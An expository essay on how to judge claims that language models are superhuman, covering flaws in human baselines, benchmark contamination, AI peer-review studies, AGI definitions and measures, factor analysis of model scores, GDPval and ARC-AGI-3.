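Yue and colleagues compared open models of up to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning. With a single attempt at each problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better, by almost 30% in some cases. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test. In one comparison, the base model solved about 9% more of the problems when each model had 128 attempts.

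Lucky guesses could produce such a result, because a model with many attempts will sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 they examined. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing abilities more reliable and sometimes narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend that range.

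Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that better training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. They identified problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They gave it solutions, written with the help of a teacher, to twenty of these problems in each of three rounds, and then continued with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion weights, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

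The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, ordinary reinforcement learning failed to extend what small models could solve given many attempts, while outside solutions helped. The gain that Cai and colleagues report can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. It is unclear whether much longer training on larger models would give a different result, but Cai and colleagues cite other work in which long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did extend the range of solvable problems.

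The dispute matters less than it seems to for the question of a human ceiling. Even if the base model sets the limit, that limit is not the ability of any person, and nobody has shown that a person could have produced everything a base model produces once in 256 attempts. Also, for anyone who has to rely on a single answer, a model that solves a problem nine times in ten is more capable than one that solves it once in a hundred attempts. A user who can check answers automatically may do well with many attempts, but a patient or a client usually can't pick the one right answer out of 256.

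Training on human text therefore does not, in principle, limit a model to human level, and the model in the chess experiment played better than the people whose games it was trained on. But those people were weak players, and the model would probably still lose more games than it won against Stockfish's level 1. Outplaying the people in a training set is a much lower standard than outplaying the best people, and only a direct comparison with strong performers can show whether a model has met the higher standard.

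## What a fair comparison with people requires

A comparison between a model and people needs two scores, and researchers have usually taken much more care over the model's. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) criticised this systematically in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* Tests of natural-language understanding (NLU) ask a person or a system, for example, to answer questions about a passage or decide whether one sentence follows from another. On SuperGLUE, a popular set of ten such tasks, language models with extra training for the tasks had overtaken the human baseline on six, and many people took the scores as evidence of superhuman ability. Declerck and colleagues looked into where the human scores came from and concluded that neither this claim nor the claim that people were still better had adequate support.

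### Who took the test

Most of the people tested were crowd workers, who do short online jobs for small payments. SuperGLUE's creators paid theirs $23.75 an hour, gave them 30 practice examples per task, and admitted only those who scored at or above the median on the practice examples. They took other human scores from earlier papers, whose standards varied. Workers on ReCoRD, a reading task, earned $3.60 an hour. Nobody reported the pay for MultiRC, another reading task. The human error rate there was 18.2%, even though each answer was either true or false. That rate probably reflects haste or faulty questions more than a limit of human reading.

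On most tasks, people also answered far fewer questions than the systems did. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The systems answered all 3,245 of them and people answered 100. The human score was 89.0% and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the human score is uncertain:

standard error = √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) ≈ 0.03

The range within two standard errors is about 83% to 95%, so the people could easily have scored higher on a different hundred questions.

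Even within SuperGLUE, "human baseline" meant different things for different tasks. For most tasks it was the score of a majority vote of several workers, which usually beats a typical individual, as it did among the podcast listeners who guessed the next word. For one task it was the average of individual scores. In SQuAD1.1, a separate reading test, the researchers scored one worker's answer against the other workers' answers, so a reasonable difference of opinion counted as an error.

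Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, provide a checklist for human baselines. It covers choosing the population to represent, recruiting participants, running the test, analysing the scores and reporting the study. They used it to review 115 published human baselines and concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between models and people. For skilled work, recruitment alone can change the result. A comparison in medicine, for instance, depends heavily on which physicians take part.

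### Beating the average and beating the best

Expert participants don't settle the matter if researchers report only their average. Suppose that experts average 50% on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that their scores follow a normal distribution, and that a model scores 65%. The model is then 1.5 standard deviations above the average:

(65 − 50) / 10 = 1.5

In a normal distribution, about 6.7% of scores lie above that point, so about 7% of such experts beat the model. The chance that at least one of n randomly chosen experts does so is

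1 − (1 − 0.067)^n

For 20 experts, this is 75%. The last column of the table shows the score that the group's best member has an even chance of exceeding.

| Experts tested | Chance that at least one beats the model | Typical top score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 50% |
| 20 | 75% | 68% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 75% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 82% |

A researcher who tested 20 of these experts could truthfully report that the model beat them by 15 points on average, even though one of the 20 probably outscored it. In a profession of thousands, hundreds of people would outscore the model.

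Part of the 10-point spread is luck, because a person whose true level is 50% will vary by about 5 points from one attempt at a 100-question test to the next. The spread in real skill is therefore √(10² − 5²), or about 8.7 points. If the model's true level is 65%, about 4% of experts are really better, and the chance of finding at least one such expert among 20 falls to 57%. A researcher can separate skill from luck by giving the top scorers a second set of questions. That requires individual scores, which Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing so that readers can see the best and worst performers as well as the average.

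### Whether the questions were new

A person who sits an exam has usually practised on old papers but hasn't seen the new one. A model may have been trained on the exam itself, including the answers, because many popular tests have been on the web for years. Declerck and colleagues cite one case involving a question set called WebQuestions. BART, an early language model, correctly answered 76% of the questions it had seen in training, but fewer than 2% of those where it had seen neither the question nor the answer.

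*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested six larger and more recent models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, for contamination on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that developers have often used to compare models with human experts. All six models were well behind the best by the time the paper appeared.

They first ran web searches for 513 of the questions. For 13.8%, the search results contained both a substantial part of the question's wording and the correct answer. This shows that a model could have read those questions, though not that it did. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, but the figure comes from a formula:

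estimated gain = accuracy × contamination rate × 0.4 = 0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04

Nothing in this calculation measures how the models did on the contaminated questions, and the result depends directly on the assumed 0.4.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o reworded 100 other questions. One version referred to important people or things only indirectly. For example, "Lincoln" might become "the president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation". Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Qwen3-235B, the best of the six models on the original wording, fell from 83.3% to 68.8%, while GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall. The size of the average drop is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by subject implies 11.5 points instead of 7. The extra step that an indirect description adds to a question could also explain the drop, and nobody tested whether people's scores would fall on the reworded questions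 too.

The third experiment tested memory more directly. The researchers hid one of the wrong options, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the hidden text. On average, the models reproduced it exactly 14.2% of the time. In a second version, the researchers hid a word from the question, and the models supplied it 47.4% of the time. Combining these results with partial matches, Reddy M and Karmakar count 72.5% of questions as memorised, which is almost certainly too many. Language models are trained to do something very close to filling in a missing word, and they can often do it for a sentence they have never seen. Some wrong options are just as easy to guess. If the other three are "both", "neither" and "only the first", the fourth is obviously "only the second". The exact matches are better evidence, since nobody could derive the wording of many wrong options from the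 question.

These experiments make it likely that models have memorised part of MMLU, but the effect on their scores is uncertain. A lead of a few points over people on an old public test is therefore weak evidence of greater ability. Memorisation is less likely when the questions were written after the model's training ended, or when the testers have kept them private. The risk is lowest for predictions about next month's events, because nobody knows the answers yet.

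### Whether the test measures the ability it names

A model can also score well on unseen questions without the ability the test is supposed to measure. Construct validity is how well a test measures the intended ability, and it is poor in some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Systems that saw only the second sentence of each pair still did surprisingly well, because the crowd workers who wrote the false examples tended to use words such as "not".

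Errors in the answer key also distort the comparison. One BoolQ question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage says that shower gel can be "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", but the official answer is yes. A careful reader would be marked wrong, while a model trained on thousands of examples from the same source may be marked right if it has learned the habits of the people who wrote the answers.

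Declerck and colleagues tried six doubtful items on people at a language-technology conference in Copenhagen. The items came from Word in Context, a SuperGLUE task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. According to the answer key, "fall" means the same in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work". Of the 24 participants who answered, 17 disagreed. The majority disagreed with the key on three of the six items. The workers in the original study, which produced the human score, weren't specialists in word meanings and had no dictionary definitions.

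Removing unclear questions can change the comparison. Nangia and Bowman looked only at questions from GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, on which five people had all agreed. The gap between people and systems widened by more than 3 points on average, and on some tasks the systems did worse on these questions than on the full set. People had evidently been losing points on unclear questions, and the systems had been gaining some.

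*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how common such weaknesses are in 445 papers from leading conferences, each presenting a test for language models. The 29 expert reviewers recorded a human baseline in 146 papers and none in 305 (the counts add up to slightly more than 445). About two thirds of the tests therefore can't support a comparison with people. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only about half argued that the test measured the intended ability. Fewer than 10% of the tests used complete real-world tasks.

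Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is good evidence of skill at such problems, but it does not predict how well a model will handle the awkward numbers in an engineer's calculation. How broad an ability is depends partly on whether results carry over to other tasks.

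### Machine translation in 2018

In 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*). They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for the system's translations and for professional ones. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who judged one sentence at a time.

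Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to choose between human and machine translations of the same material. When judging accuracy, the translators showed no significant preference on isolated sentences but preferred the human translation of whole articles. A translated article can use two names for the same company, or make it unclear who "she" is, even if each sentence looks fine on its own. For fluency, the translators preferred the human version of both isolated sentences and whole articles.

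Another group, Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way, found that many of the Chinese sentences in the test were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, which made the task easier for the machine. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translations were clearly better, and professional translators saw a wider gap than other raters did. The Microsoft team had reported its measurements openly and defined parity explicitly. But its raters were less expert and judged single sentences, so the test was not sensitive enough to detect a difference that translators could see.

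### The fact-checker SAFE

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented an automatic fact-checker called SAFE in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Jerry Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024). It uses a language model to split a long answer into factual claims, run Google searches on each one, and decide whether the results support it. SAFE's verdicts on about 16,000 claims agreed with those of human annotators from an earlier study 72% of the time. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76. They described its performance as superhuman and noted that it cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

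SAFE's lead follows from these figures. It disagreed with the annotators on 28% of claims and was right in 76% of the sampled disagreements, so the annotators were right in at most 24%:

lead = 0.28 × (0.76 − 0.24) ≈ 0.15

SAFE, an automated fact-checking system, outperformed crowdsourced annotators by at least 15 percentage points. But the annotators were not professional fact-checkers, and they had checked the claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" should require a comparison with expert human fact-checkers. A later version of the SAFE paper dropped the word and claimed only that such systems can outperform crowdsourced annotators, which the experiment did show.

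### Referee reports in 2026

In peer review, experts criticise a manuscript before a journal publishes it. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared human reviews with a language model's, and they chose their human reviewers much better than most researchers do. The 134 human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to comment on draft papers. Of the authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

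Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each of the 124 manuscripts, one with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and one with a specially written prompt and web search. The main judge was GPT-5.5, a model from another company. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), it preferred the AI review in all 132 pairs in which its choice stayed the same after the researchers reversed the order of the reviews. Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs without knowing which review was which, and they chose the AI review in 26 of the 30.

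The obvious weakness is that a model served as judge, and models can prefer text by other models. King and Worthington tried to test for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. The verdicts of three editors provide a separate check, but three is a small sample, and none of them had read the manuscripts. Musgrave argues in *The Machine Starts* that the judges may therefore have preferred the form of the AI reviews rather than their scholarship. A fluent, well-organised review can look excellent to someone who cannot tell that its main criticism is mistaken.

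The strongest reply to Musgrave is an audit that checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. According to EconoTimes, the audit found 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of claims from the AI reviews without tools (5.5%) and 152 in 956 from the human reviews (15.9%). An audit like this can catch false statements, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer found the problem that mattered most. Musgrave thinks good human reviewers concentrate on that problem, while the study judged reviews against a list of topics. The rapidPeer instructions also called for comprehensive comments, which suits a system that doesn't get tired.

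King and Worthington have a conflict of interest because they run rapidPeer, though the result went against their service. King told Times Higher Education that they had expected to find good justification for human reviewing (*AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*). They did not measure whether the AI's comments led to better papers.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used different judges and found a closer result. In the study, 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers in their own fields from the Nature family of journals. They judged the review by GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, to be at least as good as the top-rated human review on 48.6% of papers and the lowest-rated one on 73.4%. When the researchers scored individual comments and combined the results, GPT-5.2 scored higher than even the top-rated human reviewer. Its comments were more often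 significant but less often correct, whereas the Harvard audit found fewer errors in the AI reviews.

The two studies used different models and papers, so their designs can't explain the whole disagreement. But they also compared the model against different standards, "better than a good paid reviewer" and "better than the best reviewer each paper had", and specialists in a field can notice mistakes that a former editor with only the two reviews would miss. The Harvard study is good evidence that a model can write more useful-looking and more accurate comments than well-paid experts usually do, but it doesn't yet show that the model judges research better than the best of them.

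### Speed, memory and training data

A study with excellent participants and judges still has to decide what counts as the same task. One critic of the token-guessing game argued that people and models were doing different tasks, because people had to read a screen and learn an unfamiliar game, while the models received text in exactly the form they had trained on. On this view, a fair test would connect the model to a camera and a robot arm, and the model would score zero. The critic added that nobody in machine learning would call one system better than another if the second had to do several extra jobs as well.

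The difference in training raises the same issue, because people would easily outperform models if both had to learn from the same amount of text. The amount of training matters when comparing how efficiently they learn, and current evidence suggests that people learn more efficiently.

The critic's opponent accepted much of this but thought it had little to do with what a machine can do. A calculator receives its numbers directly instead of reading them off a page, yet nobody denies that it is better than people at arithmetic. He argued that employers will use a system that reliably gives better results in the conditions where they need it, whether or not the contest was fair. He made an exception for a system that had merely memorised its test material and would fail on anything else.

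The second position is more convincing on the question of whether language models can exceed people. A lawyer's years of study are part of her ability, and a fair comparison with a student would not exclude them. A model's wide reading and fast processing are likewise part of its ability, but having already read the answers to a test is not, because that advantage disappears when the questions change.

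If the model is allowed to work in the way that suits it best, people should be too, with practice, their usual tools and enough time. Suppose a model gets 90% on a test in one minute, and experts get 60% in an hour but 95% in a day. The model is superhuman in speed, which may be worth a lot of money, but the experts are more accurate when given a day. A researcher who stopped the test after an hour would find a 30-point lead for the model and might describe it as a lead in expertise.

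Researchers can also find out where a model's advantage comes from by deliberately limiting the model, as they did in one persuasion experiment. If its lead shrinks, the result helps explain the advantage, but the model is still better in normal use.

### Requirements

A convincing claim that a model is superhuman at a task needs the following:

- participants who are among the best at the task, with a score for each of them;
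- pay, practice, tools and time that allow them to do their best;
- the same questions for both sides, and enough of them that chance can't explain the difference;
- questions that the model can't have seen in training;
- answers that events or strong evidence can settle or, failing that, expert judges who see the complete work and don't know who produced it;
- a task that closely resembles the ability in the claim;
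- a clear statement of whether the model's lead is in quality, speed or cost.

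## What makes an ability broad rather than narrow

A study that met every requirement for a fair comparison could show that a model is superhuman at one task, but it would not show how far the result extends. People who call language models "broad" or "general" can mean three different things.

In one sense, a single ability is broad if it is consistent across different conditions. For example, a model that recognised skin diseases better than the best dermatologists would have a consistent ability if it kept its lead for rare and common diseases, dark and light skin, and blurred and sharp photographs. Researchers would test this by varying the diseases, patients and photographs and reporting the lead separately for each combination. In a persuasion study, they would vary the issues and the groups of listeners.

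"Broad" can also mean coverage, where one system has many abilities that may be unrelated. A phone is broad in this sense because it is a camera, a map and a calculator. To test a model for coverage, researchers need to test each ability separately and compare the model with different people each time, because the best translators aren't the best tax accountants.

The strongest claim about breadth is that a model has a general ability, a single capacity that explains its success at tasks as different as translation and tax work. High scores on many tests don't establish this, because the model may have learned each task separately from its varied training text. Success at kinds of tasks that nobody had prepared it for would be better evidence. An experimenter could also train a model on one kind of task and test whether it improves at unrelated ones.

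### Covering ten fields and leading in each

A model can outscore every human specialist on a test of many fields without being the best in any of them, so broad coverage is easy to confuse with superiority in every field. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions from ten fields, and a model scores 75 in each. Each field also has a human specialist, who scores 85 in that field and 30 in the other nine.

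| | Score in own field | Score in each other field | Average over ten fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Each specialist | 85 | 30 | 35.5 |

Each specialist's average is (85 + 9 × 30) / 10 = 35.5, so the model beats every person by 39.5 points on the whole test. But in each field it scores 10 points below that field's specialist. The headlines "AI outscores all experts" and "Experts beat AI in all ten fields" would both be accurate.

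Which result matters depends on what people would do without the model. A patient with kidney disease would see a kidney specialist, who doesn't need to know maritime law. A small charity that can afford only one adviser for all its questions would do much better with the model. The charity would get 85% of the answers right if it could send each question to the right specialist, so the model's advantage over any one adviser is that the charity doesn't have to recruit and coordinate many specialists.

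Questions that combine fields favour the model more. Suppose a question requires two independent steps, one from each of two fields, with the same chances of success as before. The model gets both right 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), and a specialist working alone about 26% (0.85 × 0.30). Two specialists who each take the step in their own field still do better than the model, succeeding 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85), but in practice they would have to find each other and notice that they need to talk.

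Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of very hard questions from dozens of academic subjects, can be misread in the same way. Specialists wrote the questions, and nobody is a specialist in more than a few of the subjects. A model can therefore outscore every individual on the whole exam while a good classicist still beats it on classics. To show that the model leads in each subject, testers would have to give leading specialists many questions written by their colleagues. With 25 questions in a subject, the standard error of a score near 50% is 10 percentage points, as large as the specialists' lead in the example. MMLU has the same limitation.

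### The grid of performance and generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) is the best-known attempt to separate breadth from skill. It classifies systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general. It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.

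| Level | Required performance | Narrow systems they placed there | General systems they placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The Go program AlphaGo | None |
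| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish; AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

From the competent level upwards, the percentiles refer only to people who have the skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, to be rated at that level. It can be much better at some tasks, and in 2023 Morris and colleagues thought that chatbots were already competent at short essays and simple programming. Their top level matches the strict sense of "superhuman". Stockfish reaches it as a narrow system, so the word needs a second dimension for breadth.

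A model's level depends on how many tasks count as "most". Imagine a model that reaches the 99th percentile on 80 of 100 tasks and does only as well as an unskilled person on the other 20. It rates as "virtuoso" if "most" means at least 75% of tasks, but only as "emerging", three levels lower, if it means at least 90%. Morris and colleagues don't set the percentage, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They also leave open which tasks belong in the test and whether any should be compulsory. The grid therefore provides terms for describing breadth, but it can't yet be used to determine whether a particular claim about breadth is true.

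According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) raises a different objection, that the grid has five levels of skill but treats generality as either present or absent. The paper therefore proposes five levels of generality as well, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. This is an improvement for language models. A model that could out-argue anyone on any political issue, in any language, would be far broader than Stockfish but far narrower than a person, and the original grid has no level between the two.

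*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that humans are a poor standard for generality because people differ too much to form one comparison group and their own competence is uneven. For example, they fail at large sums that are trivial for a machine. This is a good objection to defining generality as whatever humans have. It is a weaker objection to comparing a model with named people on named tasks, because that comparison doesn't assume that people are general.

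### Ten domains and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It specifies the abilities to test, which it takes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests. The paper divides them into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system with 100 points would be an AGI.

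| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These models scored zero for storing memories because they didn't keep learning after their training. They could use a long document during a conversation but retained nothing from it afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could total 90 points and still be badly impaired by a zero for memory, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

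Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the average with one that punishes imbalance. For n domain scores s and a chosen exponent p,

generalised mean = (average of s^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to the weakest domains. A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another gets 50 at p = 1, 40 at p = 0.5, 30 as p approaches 0 and 18 at p = −1. A system that scores 50 in both domains gets 50 at every p. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (his figure for the ordinary average) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

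The criticism of simple averages is right, but the 24% figure depends heavily on how zeros are handled. If any score in a profile is zero, the generalised mean is zero when p is 0 or lower, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. His result for GPT-5 at p = 0 is 16%. If he had replaced the zero for memory with a score of 1 out of 100, the result would have been about 39%, even though a one-point difference in memory is unimportant.

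Both measures have a more basic problem as tests for superhuman abilities. Each domain is capped at 10 points, so a system that is vastly better than people gets no more credit than one that equals them. In the speed domain, GPT-5 earned one point for reading and one for writing, both of which it does far faster than people, and lost seven points on things like reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. *A Definition of AGI* measures how much of a person's range of abilities a system covers, so a model could be the best in the world at diagnosis and still have a total of 57.

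The definition doesn't test consistency either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition treats breadth as covering the domains and doesn't require an ability to transfer to new conditions. A model might pass the reasoning questions in their usual form but fail when the format changes.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, answer part of this objection. They also use ten faculties, but propose testing each with several private tasks in different formats. They would report where the system falls within a sample of people on each faculty, rather than a total score. They acknowledge that too few tests exist for this, especially for the faculties of attention, learning, social cognition and awareness of one's own thinking.

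Burnell and colleagues' sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. That is a sensible standard for human-level ability, but it couldn't show that a system is superhuman, because the sample would include few leading mathematicians or negotiators. They acknowledge that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample, but would need further study before anyone drew conclusions.

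### What factor analysis can show

Doing well in many domains doesn't show that a model has one general ability. Psychologists have studied this question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed general intelligence as the reason. Researchers now apply the same statistical methods to language models, using benchmarks in place of intelligence tests.

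The method starts from the correlations between tests. It then looks for the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models, called the first principal component. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, this component captures

share of variance = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that a single factor explained 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. In people, the figure is usually 40 to 60%. Five unrelated tests would give 20%, and five tests would give 90% if every pair correlated at 0.875. The paper also examined how the share changed over time, using four of the tests.

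| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor has weakened because developers began building models specialised for long chains of reasoning, which improved more at mathematics than at recall. That is plausible, but the last row contains only four models, and he says the numbers are too small to confirm it. With four models, the first component would capture at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

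Even a very strong first component can have several causes. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, language models' scores on different tests could correlate because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, because models learn from overlapping collections of text, or because developers work to improve the same well-known scores. Krakauer therefore distinguishes a general factor that statistically summarizes the correlations from one that causes them, and his data establish only the first.

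Model size is another possible explanation. Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), argues that the factors found in earlier studies are largely proxies for size. In one of those studies, of 29 models, the most important factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights. When Kearns added size to the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared and predictions for unfamiliar tests improved. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the largest study he reviews, by Ilić and Gignac, a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance among 591 models, and size explained only a quarter of the variation in that factor.

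These correlations can't show whether models are better than people, because the data include only models. If every model had scored 30 points lower on every test, the correlations would be the same. Models could therefore have a strong general factor and still be worse than people at everything, or have a weak one and be better at everything for unrelated reasons.

### Work in 44 occupations

Tests of professional work come closer to measuring abilities that people value. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI project, collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, film editors and estate agents. The project took the nine sectors that contribute most to American economic output and chose the occupations with the highest total pay in each, counting only those in which most of the work was digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote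 the tasks from their own work and produced the documents, spreadsheets or designs that each task required.

For 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation, other professionals in the same field compared a model's work with the human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1 from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. In later results from the project, the top model reached roughly 74%.

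These percentages count ties as wins for the model, so a model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50%. If 10% of comparisons were ties, it would score 55%. Disagreement among graders, however, lowers the score of a model that is better than the experts. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and graders made independent mistakes, each grader would be right about 82% of the time, so even a model that was better on every task would win only about 82% of comparisons. The graders may also have recognised some of the models, since OpenAI's used many dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

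A score of 74% means that the model usually matches or beats an experienced professional, which is a much stronger result than outscoring crowd workers. The model may not beat the best professionals, because every comparison was with one expert's work and graders still preferred that work about a quarter of the time. It also may not lead in every occupation. With five tasks per occupation, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so a model could be excellent in 35 occupations and poor in nine without this being visible in the published average. The graders' comments suggest some unevenness, with Claude strongest on layout and appearance and GPT-5 strongest on accuracy and following instructions.

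The tasks also leave out much of what professionals do. Each came with a complete description and the files it required, and the model had one attempt. It never had to find out what a client wanted, persuade a colleague or remember past disputes. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, performance fell. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks, extending the range to 80 occupations. These take an expert a median of 4 hours, compared with 2.34 hours for the public GDPval tasks. The paper offers them for future tests and reports results only for the original 220.

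The Remote Labor Index tests models on whole freelance projects, judged by whether a client would accept the result. Long projects are especially hard because errors accumulate. If a project has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the project without an error only about 60% of the time. A person with less skill at each step can do better by noticing and fixing mistakes along the way. Burnell and colleagues say applied tests should accompany any profile of separate faculties, and they cite this index and GDPval as examples.

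### Games without instructions

GDPval measures work for which training text is plentiful. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, by contrast, designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure how well a system copes with something unfamiliar. The player enters a small turn-based game with no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People have solved every game. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026).

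Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% in one that uses features OpenAI designed for Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference: the standard set-up lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the other preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure.

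The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other models, but 99.9% seems fairer for comparing it with people, because a person playing a game doesn't have to write down every useful thought before each move and then forget the rest. Still, the 37-point gap shows that the ability isn't consistent across conditions, although users will normally encounter it in favourable ones. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard software, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed, but never below 96.7% with OpenAI's software.

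ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. Astra, with OpenAI's software, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. It clearly beat the typical successful player, but a comparison with the median doesn't show whether it also beats the best players.

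Astra's result is better evidence of a general ability than a high exam score, because the model had to work out the rules of each game while playing it. But the games are all small, predictable worlds with a definite goal, and a developer could train a model on many similar ones. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone, but says the test doesn't represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

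### Playing chess badly

Some language models that do well on professional tasks have been poor at chess. The most recent figures come from *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a July blog post about a test called ChessBench. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was rated 1149, about the level of a casual player. Grandmasters start at 2500. If ChessBench ratings were comparable to human ones, the model would score about one point in every 2,400 games against a grandmaster rated 2500.

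The model forfeited up to 8.5% of its games by making an illegal move, and weaker models forfeited up to about a third. People who know the rules almost never do this. The post attributes the problem to the models' failure to keep track of the position. As evidence, it reports that a version of Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time unaided and 73% of the time when given a list of the legal moves. But a person who could read would pick a legal move from such a list nearly every time, so losing track of the position can't be the only problem.

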